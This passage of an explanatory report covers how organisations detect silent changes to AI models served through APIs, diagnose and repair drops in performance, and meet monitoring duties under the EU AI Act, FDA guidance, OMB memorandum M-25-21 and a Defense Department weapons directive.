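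Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered in ways a provider might. The changes included quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save money, and watermarking, which adjusts word choice so that the provider can later recognise its own text. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm risk, the median chance of detecting a change was 77.4%, but it was much lower for a mild reduction in precision. The test could also detect further training on computer code even though the prompts asked the model to continue Wikipedia articles, so a probe doesn't have to cover the subject of an update.

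In the summer of 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints, each of which was one model offered by one provider. Eleven differed from the Llama versions that Meta had published. Each test cost less than $1. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the providers whose endpoints passed, but the team did not share its results with any provider before publication.

#### Cheaper probes

A dollar per test becomes expensive if a customer tests every hour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reduces the cost by using more of the information in each answer. Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the most likely next word fragments. The team sends the single letter "x", requests one fragment of output and records these values. The values fluctuate even when the model has not changed, so the test compares averages over several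 requests.

The researchers made 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models and compared three methods. AUC is here the probability that a test gives a higher value for an altered model than for an unaltered one:

| Method | AUC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Test by Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one word fragment | 0.915 | $0.14 |

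The margins of error for the first and last methods overlap, so the clear advantage over a benchmark is the lower price. Gao and colleagues' test did worse than in their own experiments mainly because many of these changes were very small, some only a single step of further training.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, but nobody confirmed them. Two providers declined to give details, and one of them said it makes changes regularly. The team compared each day's results with the previous day's, which works well for sudden changes but could miss slow ones, so a customer should also compare each day's results with the original baseline.

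*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs only a model's text output, because just 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The test uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two words are almost equally likely to begin the response. With randomness set to its minimum, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but on a border input it alternates between the two. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same first word every time.

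To find border inputs, a tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce different answers. The team used five such prompts, three times each, in every test. If an unchanged model picks each of two words half the time, it has a 1/4 chance of giving the same word three times in a row. The chance that this happens on all five prompts is about one in 1,000. With hourly tests, that would still happen about nine times a year, so the tester should repeat the test before concluding that the model has changed.

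On altered open models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year, while a version of Gao and colleagues' test cost $67 to reach 0.88. The researchers followed 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes that lasted at least four days. One provider, Together AI, confirmed one of these changes in its public change log. Requests for a Mistral model had started going to a different, larger model. Border inputs don't carry over from one model to another, so after such a change the customer has to find new ones.

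#### What a probe can miss

A probe tests only the requests it sends, so it can miss a fault that affects few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault first appeared, it affected 0.8% of requests, so a probe of 250 requests would have hit it about twice. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes the same problem with a dishonest provider that uses a cheaper model for only a small share of requests. A provider may also recognise a test, and a prompt containing only "x" is easy to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a provider could send unusual prompts to the original model and everything else to a substitute. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026), which concerns resellers of model access, tests each prompt separately and combines the results using a method suited to cases where a few prompts provide most of the evidence.

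One-word probes also miss changes that appear only later in an answer, such as shorter letters caused by a changed setting. The insurer should add a few of its real letter prompts, with its standing instructions, and compare the whole outputs.

*API-TAIL* points out that a difference between a service and a local copy of the model does not prove that the provider has swapped it for another, because honest providers choose different settings, standing instructions and software. Comparing the service with its own past avoids this problem, but a change over time could equally come from new settings, new hardware or a new model, and the probe doesn't show which.

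It also doesn't show whether the letters have got worse. For code-writing tasks, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Two services can write very different code that is equally good or bad. A more sensitive probe will also detect more harmless changes, such as a single step of further training, which is unlikely to affect a letter about a burst pipe.

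At these prices, the insurer can run a probe every hour and use the results to decide when to run more expensive tests. If a repeated probe confirms a change, staff run the 200 anchor letters three times and compare the share of correct letters with the baseline of 92.5%. The seven-week cycle of scored letters continues even if the probe detects no change, because an unchanged model will write wrong letters if someone replaces the policy documents it reads.

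## How is the cause found, and what should be done about it?

An alarm shows that results have changed, but the right repair depends on the cause. Guan and colleagues say that using the same correction for every problem is like treating a patient without a diagnosis. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) points out that drift tests alone often give little information about whether a shift comes from a fault inside the system, such as an error in reading a file, or from something outside it, such as the season.

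Finding the cause can take days, so if the possible harm is serious, the insurer should limit it first, for example by sending all home claims to staff.

### The order of diagnosis

The insurer should begin with the measurement itself, because a fault there would make every later comparison misleading.

1. **Check the scoring and the data.** Staff rescore some outputs from earlier waves and count the missing or unusual values in each input field.
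2. **Compare the anchor set with the live sample.** Staff score the anchor set twice, once against the stored answers and once against answers that follow the current rules.
3. **Split the results by kind of case and kind of error.** A fall in one group narrows the search.
4. **Compare the dates with the change log.** The change began before the alarm, so staff should search around its estimated start.
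5. **Rerun the old version on current cases.** If the last version that worked is still available, staff give it the same recent claims as the current one.

| Result | What it points to |
|---|---|
| Staff or the model judge now give old outputs lower scores | A change in scoring |
| One input field is suddenly empty much more often | A fault in the data supply |
| The live score falls, but recovers after weighting to the baseline mix | A change in the mix of cases |
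| The anchor score holds with the stored answers but falls with current ones | A changed rule |
| The anchor score falls, and the old version does better on the same cases | An update to the model |
| The anchor score falls, and the old version does equally badly | Something around the model, such as data preparation, tools or servers |

The last two rows assume that staff swap only the model and leave the surrounding software unchanged. Several causes can also occur together.

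Zhang and Esposito's study of an interviewing agent shows why the measurement should be checked first. Of the agent's critical failures, 73% involved sound and picture that were out of sync. In August, an engineer noted that when a candidate reconnected during an interview, a second recording overwrote the first. Reviewers may therefore have blamed the agent for some faults that existed only in the recording.

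*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025) works through an imagined case in which a company uses a model to predict which customers might leave and should get a special offer. Offers rise by 22% in a week, but the company must wait a month to learn whether the predictions were right. The team finds that the model was successfully retrained four days earlier and that customers' average recorded activity has dropped. Customers' ages have not changed, and there was no public holiday that could explain the drop. The team then finds that a new software kit leaves an old data field empty in about 35% of events. If the company had retrained the model without fixing this, the model would have learned to treat missing records as inactivity.

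Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, found a similar fault in real data. A model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Their method identified the number of emergency visits as a possible explanation for both a change in inputs and a change in outcomes. When one variable may explain both, its definition may have changed, and the two hospitals had in fact extracted this number differently. After the team corrected this, the method no longer found a significant loss of accuracy from changed inputs in any subgroup.

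Searching for affected subgroups takes a lot of data. In one of the team's simulations, with 8,000 cases from each setting, the method detected a change in outcomes that affected only one subgroup in just 56% of attempts, compared with 26% for the best alternative.

### Dividing a drop into causes

Suppose that home claims rise from 30% to 60% in the storm season and that the insurer also introduces a new rule on roof damage. The system's accuracy on home claims falls from 83% to 73%, while its accuracy on motor claims stays at 93%. Overall accuracy would then be:

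| | Old rule (83% on home claims) | New rule (73% on home claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Old mix, 30% home claims | 90% | 87% |
| New mix, 60% home claims | 87% | 81% |

Accuracy has fallen by 9 points, from 90% to 81%. Singh and colleagues divide such a drop by changing the mix first and the relation between inputs and answers second:

- **Case mix, P(X):** 90 − 87 = 3 points
- **Changed answers, P(Y|X):** 87 − 81 = 6 points

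In the opposite order, the new rule accounts for 3 points and the mix for 6. Both calculations are correct. The rule causes a larger drop when there are more home claims, so part of the drop comes from the two causes acting together. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each cause's contribution over all possible orders. Here, the average is 4.5 points for each cause.

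Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, take a different route, because one can compare old and new answers only for cases that occur in both periods. If the insurer began to cover boats, it would have no earlier accuracy on boat claims to compare with. They therefore calculate the effect of changed answers on a shared mix, in which each kind of case has a weight proportional to

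p × q/(p + q)

where p is its old share and q its new one. In the example, the shared mix is 56% motor and 44% home claims. Moving from the old mix to the shared one costs 1.4 points, the new rule costs 4.4, and moving on to the new mix costs 3.2. When cases have many features, a classifier learns to tell old cases from new ones, and the cases that it can't confidently place get the most weight.

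All these calculations assume that the model stayed the same, and they depend on how much detail the insurer records about each claim. If storms bring more complicated home claims but the records say only "motor" or "home", the extra difficulty will look like a change in P(Y|X). The results are also subject to sampling error. With 700 hand-checked claims in each period, the 6 points in the first calculation have a standard error of about 2.2 points.

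The size of each part can guide the repair. Cai and colleagues trained models on US census data to predict who has a job, and created several problems on purpose:

| Problem | Repair | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Model from West Virginia, without data on education, used in Maryland | Add education | 61%, then 70% |
| Too many people aged 25 or under in the training data | Give existing data on older people more weight | 69%, then 80% |
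| Nobody over 25 in the training data | Collect data on older people | 66%, then 73% |

In the first case, the method attributed much of the loss to P(Y|X), although no rule had changed. People in Maryland had more education, and the model couldn't take this into account. When the P(Y|X) part is large, investigators should therefore look for missing information as well as changed rules. Since the team had created the problems, the tests show that the method can point to a known cause, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

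*Why did the Model Fail?* notes that many shifts in the data have no effect on a particular model and that some improve its performance. The largest shift is therefore not necessarily the one to repair.

### What a release comparison can show

Once staff suspect an update, they can compare scores before and after it. Zhang and Esposito did this with the two batches of interviews on each side of a date, after adjusting for differences between reviewers:

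| Date in 2026 | Event | Change in reliability index (standard deviations) | Change in critical failures (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April | Release | +0.20 | +4.70 |
| 23 April | Vendor launched a model that the agent did not use | +0.02 | +3.97 |
| 16 July | Release | 0.00 | −0.75 |
| 29 July | Release | +0.12 | −0.73 |

The index and critical failures both rose after the April release, so a firm that looked only at the index would have called the release a success. The release combined a newer voice model, a rewritten speech component and a large change to the prompt. Even if it caused both increases, the comparison can't show which part was responsible.

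The vendor's launch on 23 April served as a placebo date. The agent ran on a fixed model version, so the launch should not have affected it, and a change in scores at that date would have cast doubt on the method. The index barely moved, which Zhang and Esposito take as support for linking the earlier rise to the release.

This check is weaker than it looks, because the two comparisons share three of their four batches. One of the two batches before the launch also came before the release, so a lasting rise of 0.20 at the release should have produced a rise of about 0.10 at the placebo date. The measured rise was 0.02, but its standard error was 0.07, so the difference could be due to chance. The overlap may also explain why critical failures appeared to rise at a date when nothing had changed.

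Four batches are also too few for a reliable test. Treating every recording as independent gives a p-value of 0.008 for the April rise in the index, but allowing for the conditions that recordings in a batch share raises it to 0.29. A network problem or an unusual group of candidates can affect a whole batch, so scoring more recordings from the same four batches would not make the test reliable. Zhang and Esposito therefore compare the sizes of the changes and do not claim to have proven any effects. The insurer can get better evidence by randomly dividing claims between the old and new versions during the same weeks.

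The largest single shift in the index, a rise of 0.34 standard deviations, came between 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the last release. The April release may have taken several batches to show its full effect, or someone may have changed a setting that the code records did not cover. The vendor may have updated the model under the same version name, or the candidates may have changed. If the insurer's change log covers only code releases, the lack of an entry is poor evidence that the system stayed the same.

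### Choosing a response

Some alarms call for no change to the model at all. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, point out that a technical fault behind the scenes can look like degradation in a model that is still accurate. The team should then repair the data supply. In other cases it has six main options:

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
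|---|---|---|
| Watch | The score is unusual but above the limit for harm, and the cause is probably temporary | A slow decline continues |
| Recalibrate | The model ranks cases well, but its probabilities are too high or too low | One correction for everyone leaves errors in some groups |
| Retrain | The relation between inputs and answers has changed, and enough new cases have reliable answers | The new model does worse on some cases |
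| Roll back | An update caused the fall | Old faults return, or the old version does not fit current rules |
| Restrict | The fault affects cases that staff can identify | Staff have more work |
| Withdraw | Serious harm continues and no smaller step stops it quickly | Users lose a service they rely on |

Monitoring the system is enough for the storm season, when accuracy was 87%. The insurer should restrict the system by sending all 80 daily water-leak claims to staff, which the new policy terms require anyway. That raises the share of correctly sorted claims from 83.6% to 90.8% without retraining. If a new version of the letter model leaves out required facts, the insurer should go back to the old version while it is still available.

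Recalibration changes a model's probabilities with a simple formula:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Recalibration replaces the log-odds of each predicted risk p, ln(p/(1 − p)), with a + b × ln(p/(1 − p)). Changing a raises or lowers all risks, and changing b makes them more or less extreme. Suppose patients with a predicted risk of 20% now have a true risk of 10%. If b stays at 1, a must be −0.81, which changes a predicted risk of 40% to 23%. Recalibration with a positive b keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't help a model that has begun to rank them badly.

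Recalibration needs far less data than retraining because its formula has only two numbers to estimate. *Emerging technologies for early risk stratification and precision management*, a review on diabetic kidney disease, recommends starting with recalibration and moving to partial or full retraining if necessary. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes a kidney-injury model that a team monitored for six years. One retraining and two recalibrations kept it well calibrated, while the original version came to overstate the risk.

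Operators can withdraw a model temporarily. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) describes a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Its operators then switched it off for a time.

### How retraining can do harm

Retraining automatically after an alarm, as some teams do, would not fix the insurer's water-leak problem. The CUSUM detector would raise an alarm within five days, but true outcomes take 60 days to arrive, so every claim available for retraining would follow the old terms and the new model would repeat the old mistakes. Retraining on faulty data causes a different problem. If the garage network mistakenly includes tax in its estimates and the insurer retrains on them, the model will learn to expect inflated amounts and go wrong again when the garages correct the error.

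#### Groups that lose

An update can raise a model's average performance and still harm some people. Singh and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts who has public health insurance, trained in Nebraska and used in Louisiana. Retraining it for everyone raised its overall AUC from 0.692 to 0.730, but in one subgroup the retrained model's AUC was 0.418, worse than chance. A targeted update, which changed the model only for the group and variables their method had identified, reached 0.748 overall and 0.664 in that subgroup.

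The subgroup result is uncertain, with 95% intervals of 0.25 to 0.59 for the retrained model and 0.47 to 0.84 for the targeted one. The team also chose the subgroup because the retrained model did badly there, which biases the comparison towards the targeted update. It is still sound practice to compare the old and new models group by group before release.

In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis and colleagues examined gaps between groups over a longer period. They trained models to predict death, readmission and pneumonia, using operations from 2013 at US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals, and followed the models until 2023. The data covered 1.74 million operations. When ADWIN detected worsening calibration, they used a statistical procedure to choose between leaving the model alone and three increasingly flexible forms of recalibration. The mortality model needed two recalibrations,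 the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six.

These updates affected overall performance more than they affected the gaps between Black and White patients or between women and men. When a gap had started to change, an update sometimes closed it and sometimes widened it. The study was exploratory and did not correct for its many comparisons, but it shows that even a mild update aimed at the whole population can have uneven effects.

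#### Outcomes that the system has changed

A system can also affect which correct answers become known. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulates a model that advises doctors not to order a laboratory test when it is confident of the result. If doctors always follow the advice, nobody finds out whether those confident predictions were right. Adjusting for how often doctors ignore the advice is unreliable, because their reasons may not be in the records. The paper's remedy is to use a random number generator to help decide which tests go ahead, so that analysts know each test's chance of being done and can weight the results correctly.

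The insurer faces the same problem if nobody examines claims after the system has paid them. Of the 100 claims that the system missorts each day, it might wrongly pay 30. Those 30 would appear as correct in the records, so measured accuracy would be 93% instead of 90%, and retraining on those records would teach the model to pay similar claims. The random hand checks prevent this as long as they include paid claims and the insurer uses their results for training.

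In other cases the outcome is visible, but the system's advice has altered it. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls the usual practice, replacing the model with one trained on these altered outcomes, "naive model replacement". Suppose some patients have a 20% risk of a serious complication without treatment, and a hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 15%. Treatment halves the risk, so the records show complications in 10% of these patients. A model trained on those records predicts 10%, the hospital stops treating them, and their risk returns to 20%. The next update would predict 20% again, and the cycle could repeat.

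This is a practical concern for SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions in Scotland. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* explains that when the team developed the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third and might act on it. A team in this position should record who received a warning and what treatment followed, so that the new model can take both into account.

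*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of feedback, arguing that repeated retraining tends to find the factors in outcomes that do not depend on the model, even when the model's own influence on outcomes is stronger. The proofs assume particular forms of feedback and describe the eventual result of repeated retraining, so they do little to address earlier harm, such as patients going untreated after the first biased update.

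### Why each update needs a new baseline

Suppose an update raises the insurer's accuracy from 90% to 94%. If accuracy later falls back to 90%, a detector that still uses the old baseline will treat the result as normal. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, recommend locking the model version for each release and recording the data and software behind it. They also recommend reassessing performance whenever the model is retrained, a decision threshold changes, or the way the system reads its inputs changes.

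Rebuilding a model can change it. SPARRA's developers trained the fourth version in a secure environment and could not take the trained model out, because it might reveal patient data. They trained it again elsewhere, using different software and splitting the data differently, then compared the new model's ranking and calibration with the original results.

The insurer can collect a new version's first baseline before anyone relies on that version. *High Time for Pathology AI* (Yousef, Attia and colleagues, 2026) describes silent deployment, in which a system processes live cases but staff do not see its answers. This tests accuracy and technical reliability under real conditions, but not how staff will respond to the answers, so the insurer needs another wave after the release.

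The limit for harm should stay at 85% when the baseline changes, or a series of small losses could go unnoticed.

### What monitoring is worth without repair

Monitoring has no value if its results would not change which repairs a firm makes. Zhang and Esposito use an example with two possible faults to show how that value depends on the number of repairs a firm can make. Exactly one fault is real, and each is equally likely to be the real one. The real fault costs 10 units, and a repair costs 1 unit.

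| Repairs the firm can make | Expected gain without monitoring | Gain with monitoring | Value of monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Two | 8 | 9 | 1 |

Test results are most valuable when a firm can repair only some of its problems and has to choose which. For example, a firm that has two possible causes to consider but can make only one repair has to guess without test results, and half the time it repairs the wrong thing. If it can repair both, test results save only the cost of the unnecessary repair.

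The interviewing firm made only three releases in five months, even though it had new findings every two weeks. Critical failures peaked around 9 May, but the next release came on 16 July. Unless the firm was deliberately bundling its changes, this suggests that it found problems faster than it could fix them.

The records don't show whether the findings led to any repairs. None of the 27 groups of code changes cites a finding. Of these groups, 63% came within a week of reviewers completing their scores, compared with 67% expected by chance, but this comparison would often have missed a real link. The problem behind the sharp fall in ratings on the firm's test channel never reached production. Preventing such a release would be a benefit of monitoring, but nobody recorded whether the engineers acted on the ratings or on their own tests.

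Reviewers cost the firm $7,806 a month. In September, candidates filed about 428 fewer complaints about interviews than they would have if the ratio of complaints to reports of technical problems had stayed at its May level. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, monitoring had to cause at least 18% of that reduction to pay for itself. The average monthly reduction since June was much smaller. Zhang and Esposito recommend that a firm test whether monitoring caused the reduction by recording which finding led to each repair and deliberately varying how intensively it tests over time. The firm has to plan both before monitoring starts.

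## What monitoring do laws and official guidance require?

Laws and official guidance direct many organisations to monitor their AI systems but let them design most of the monitoring themselves. None of the general rules below sets a sample size, a testing interval or a maximum acceptable fall in accuracy. They differ more in who must monitor and in which changes oblige an organisation to test again or stop. NIST's report AI 800-4 describes the difficulties of monitoring but sets no requirements.

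### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act applies its monitoring duties to high-risk systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) and sensitive uses such as recruitment and credit scoring (Annex III). Annex III covers insurance only where AI assesses risks or sets prices for life and health cover. The duties would probably not apply to the insurer's sorting of motor and home claims, but they would apply to a rented model that helps it price life insurance.

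The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The European Commission's *Article 72*, as amended in July 2026, sets out the provider's duties. The provider must run a monitoring system proportionate to the technology and its risks. It must collect and analyse performance data from deployers or other sources throughout the AI system's lifetime, and use them to check that the AI system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, it must also examine how the AI system interacts with others. The technical documentation includes a written monitoring plan.

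One of those requirements, in Article 15, is an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. The Act sets no figure, but the provider must declare one in the instructions for use. If the vendor of the life-insurance model declares an AUC of 0.80, it has set its own standard for judging later results.

The deployer's part is in the European Commission's *Article 26*. The insurer would have to monitor the model on the basis of the vendor's instructions and pass relevant findings back to the vendor. Two kinds of event require more:

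- **A risk.** If the insurer has reason to think that the model may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use. It must also inform the vendor or distributor and the authorities without undue delay.
- **A serious incident.** The insurer must immediately inform the vendor, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

An ordinary fall in accuracy would not necessarily meet either condition. Monitoring quality also depends heavily on the vendor's instructions, because a deployer can follow vague instructions and still miss a decline. Article 13 requires the instructions to describe necessary maintenance and its frequency, so the vendor also decides how often maintenance happens.

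Deployers that control the input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. This is close to a duty to monitor for input drift, although the Act does not specify a test for it.

Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months of logs would cover the 60 days that the insurer waits for a claim's outcome, but would not allow a comparison between one January and the next. The minimum is far too short to measure accuracy in life insurance, where outcomes arrive over decades.

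If EU financial law already regulates a financial institution's internal governance, the institution meets the deployer's monitoring duty by following those rules. The AI Act might therefore add little to what the insurer's own supervisor expects.

#### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the main duties of providers and deployers, including deployers' monitoring duty in Article 26. These now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

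Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not mention. *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI*, an entry in the legal tracker Digital Policy Alert, concludes that providers of AI in most Annex I products have had to monitor since 2 August 2026. This follows from the dates alone, but it is hard to see what the duty would achieve in practice, because providers would have to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

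The Omnibus also exempts high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems already on sale in October 2026 appear to be exempt. A provider therefore has a good argument for waiting until the later dates, though the text is not conclusive.

The exemption could last much longer than the postponement. Suppose the vendor launches its life-insurance model in November 2027. If mortality patterns then shift and the model becomes less accurate, it stays exempt as long as its design is unchanged. A significant redesign to repair the model would end the exemption, so the vendor has a reason to leave a degraded model alone. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

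The Omnibus also weakened the common format for monitoring plans. The earlier text, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* reproduces, gave the Commission until 2 February 2026 to adopt a binding template and a list of elements for every plan. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the Annex III rules start to apply. The European Union argues that this lets providers fit monitoring to their own organisation. But authorities may then receive plans with different measures and time periods, which would make it harder to compare vendors of the same kind of system.

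### Medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many AI devices before sale. If a manufacturer later makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it normally needs a new review. Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers avoid this by agreeing a predetermined change control plan with the FDA in advance. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends three parts:

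1. A description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. A protocol for each change, covering the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass criteria, and the release.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they could affect one another.

For example, the maker of a chest X-ray tool might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require the new version to detect at least as many collapsed lungs as the old one on a fixed set of images. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission. Adding a new disease for the tool to detect would fall outside this plan and would probably require a new review.

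The plan is voluntary and covers changes to the device, so agreeing to one does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to look for changes in patients or hospitals. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions, but a slow decline in performance may never produce an event that anyone recognises as reportable. A January 2025 draft addressed this more directly by recommending that manufacturers describe how they would monitor performance after release.

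*FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, a commentary by the law firm Fenwick, describes how the FDA first proposed a separate regulatory route for algorithms that adapt. The agency later turned to recommendations for a device's whole life cycle, including continuous monitoring.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies, hospitals and others how they measure the performance of AI devices in real use. The agency acknowledged that many devices are tested mainly retrospectively or on static benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. It asked which measures respondents use, over what period, what prompts more intensive testing, and how they define and respond to degradation. It was particularly interested in methods already working at scale in clinics.

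Comments on the FDA's request closed on 1 December 2025. The FDA stated that the request was neither draft nor final guidance and did not set out the agency's expectations. Its questions still suggest that the FDA had no settled definition of degradation, since they ask for one. The document also uses "data drift", "concept drift" and "model drift" interchangeably, so a manufacturer that answers should specify which kind of change it means.

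### US federal agencies

The main document for civilian agencies is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Its strictest rules apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. For instance, an agency must presume that a system for detecting benefit fraud is high-impact if decisions rest mainly on its output.

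Agencies must test such systems before use and then, "where feasible", keep testing them and have people review them periodically. The monitoring must be able to detect unforeseen circumstances, changes to the system after deployment, and changes to the context of use or the associated data. These cover most causes of drift, including those that don't change the software. Agencies must also respond with "appropriate mitigations", but OMB does not define "appropriate".

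Each system needs an impact assessment that includes a schedule for periodic reassessment and states what the agency will reassess after a significant modification. OMB defines a significant modification as an update to the AI, or to the conditions or context of its use, that changes its impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document these practices, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Whether they must stop depends on whether they follow the practices, not on test results. If the fraud system's accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, an agency that noticed and took suitable steps could keep using it, while an agency with no monitoring would have to stop even if accuracy was still 90%.

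Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from these requirements if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably obstruct critical work. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and confirm every year that it is still valid, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons for it.

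Many agencies buy their AI, and the memorandum encourages them to write performance monitoring into contracts. It also advises them to make sure that vendors do not train on the test data. This can conflict with another provision, which lets an agency without access to a model test it before release by giving the vendor evaluation data and receiving the results. An agency that does this should withhold some unused cases from the vendor.

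The Biden and Trump administrations' memoranda on AI both contain minimum risk-management practices. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces them to the same decade of work by civil society, industry and academia. Agencies therefore have some reason to treat monitoring as a lasting obligation.

### US defence

M-25-21 does not govern AI in national security systems, and OMB exempts the intelligence agencies from its minimum practices. The Department of Defense has its own test policy, which is most specific about weapons. The January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems.

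The directive requires realistic testing before use and further testing after changes. Software changes require regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that critical safety features still work. If the way the system operates changes, for example through machine learning, it must be tested again to show that it is still safe and works as intended. A weapon that learns in the field can therefore need new tests even if no engineer has released an update. But this requirement would not cover a frozen model that recognises vehicles less well because an enemy has changed camouflage.

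Other AI, such as software that plans repairs, falls outside the directive. In November 2023 the Department's Chief Digital and AI Office published a Responsible AI Toolkit for projects of all kinds. It guides teams through assessments from design to use, ending with continuous monitoring to detect problems. It helps teams decide what to monitor but does not set a pass mark. In December 2024 the Department issued a manual, DoDM 5000.101, on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

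Richard and colleagues propose requiring new approval for military agents after any marked change in behaviour. This rule would go further than the directive does for weapons.

### How the rules compare

| Rule | Who must act | What they check | How often | What triggers action | Number or method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Provider | Performance and continued compliance | Throughout the system's life; no interval | Evidence that the system no longer complies | None; the provider declares the accuracy level |
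| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Operation, according to the instructions | No interval | A risk to health, safety or rights; a serious incident | None; logs for at least six months |
| FDA change control plan | Manufacturer that chooses to have one | Planned changes to the device | At each change | A change outside the plan | The manufacturer's own criteria, which the FDA reviews |
| OMB M-25-21 | Federal agency | Performance, security, context and data | Periodically; the agency sets the schedule | Adverse effects; a significant modification; missing practices | None |
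| Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department weapon programmes | Safety and intended operation | After changes | A change to the system, including through learning | Regression tests; no general pass mark |

The most important difference between these requirements is whether they cover a fall in accuracy when the system itself has not changed, as happened when the insurer introduced new policy terms on water leaks. Monitoring under Article 72 or M-25-21 should reveal such a fall. But an FDA change control plan and Directive 3000.09 require new tests when the device or weapon changes, and the EU's exemption for older systems ends only when their design changes.

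OMB's definition of a significant modification is broader because it also covers changes in the conditions of use. A federal agency that changed its eligibility rules but not its model would have good reason to treat earlier test results as out of date. Organisations under the other rules can adopt the same trigger voluntarily.

### What is known about compliance

There is little evidence on how well organisations follow these rules, and most of it concerns paperwork. Dolin and colleagues cite a review which found that only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the FDA include a plan for surveillance after deployment. This figure doesn't measure how many manufacturers monitor their devices, since some may do so without a plan and others may neglect the plan they have. Even so, a hospital that buys a tool without a plan can't assume that the manufacturer will notice a decline in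 its performance.

IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from an association of privacy professionals, describes problems among companies preparing for Article 26 of the Act. According to the article, most medium-sized companies have record-keeping rules, but they often can't prove that these rules cover a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve its logs. This is a practitioner's view, and the article gives no figures. Nobody can yet measure compliance with Article 26, because it does not apply until December 2027.

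US agencies have to publish more. OMB requires compliance plans every two years, an annual inventory of AI uses from most agencies, and summaries of waivers. These documents can show whether an agency claims to have the required practices. But they don't have to include accuracy over time, the number of alarms or the delay before a repair, so outsiders could not use them to judge whether the monitoring works.

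Fines may eventually provide better evidence of what the Commission's AI Office accepts as adequate monitoring, because the office must publish its decisions on them. Under the Omnibus, the office alone supervises many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, though not those in regulated products. It can fine these providers for breaking any applicable provision, including those missing from the Act's main list of fines, which does not name Article 72.

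### Should the rules contain numbers?

Regulators have good reasons to avoid a universal threshold. A 5-point fall in accuracy may be tolerable when staff can correct a wrongly sorted claim, but unacceptable in a tool that detects strokes. A fixed limit also works badly unless it accounts for sample size. If the insurer's system is still 90% accurate, a random sample of 50 claims will show accuracy below 85% about 12% of the time. An insurer that had to suspend its system after each such result would often do so when accuracy had not fallen.

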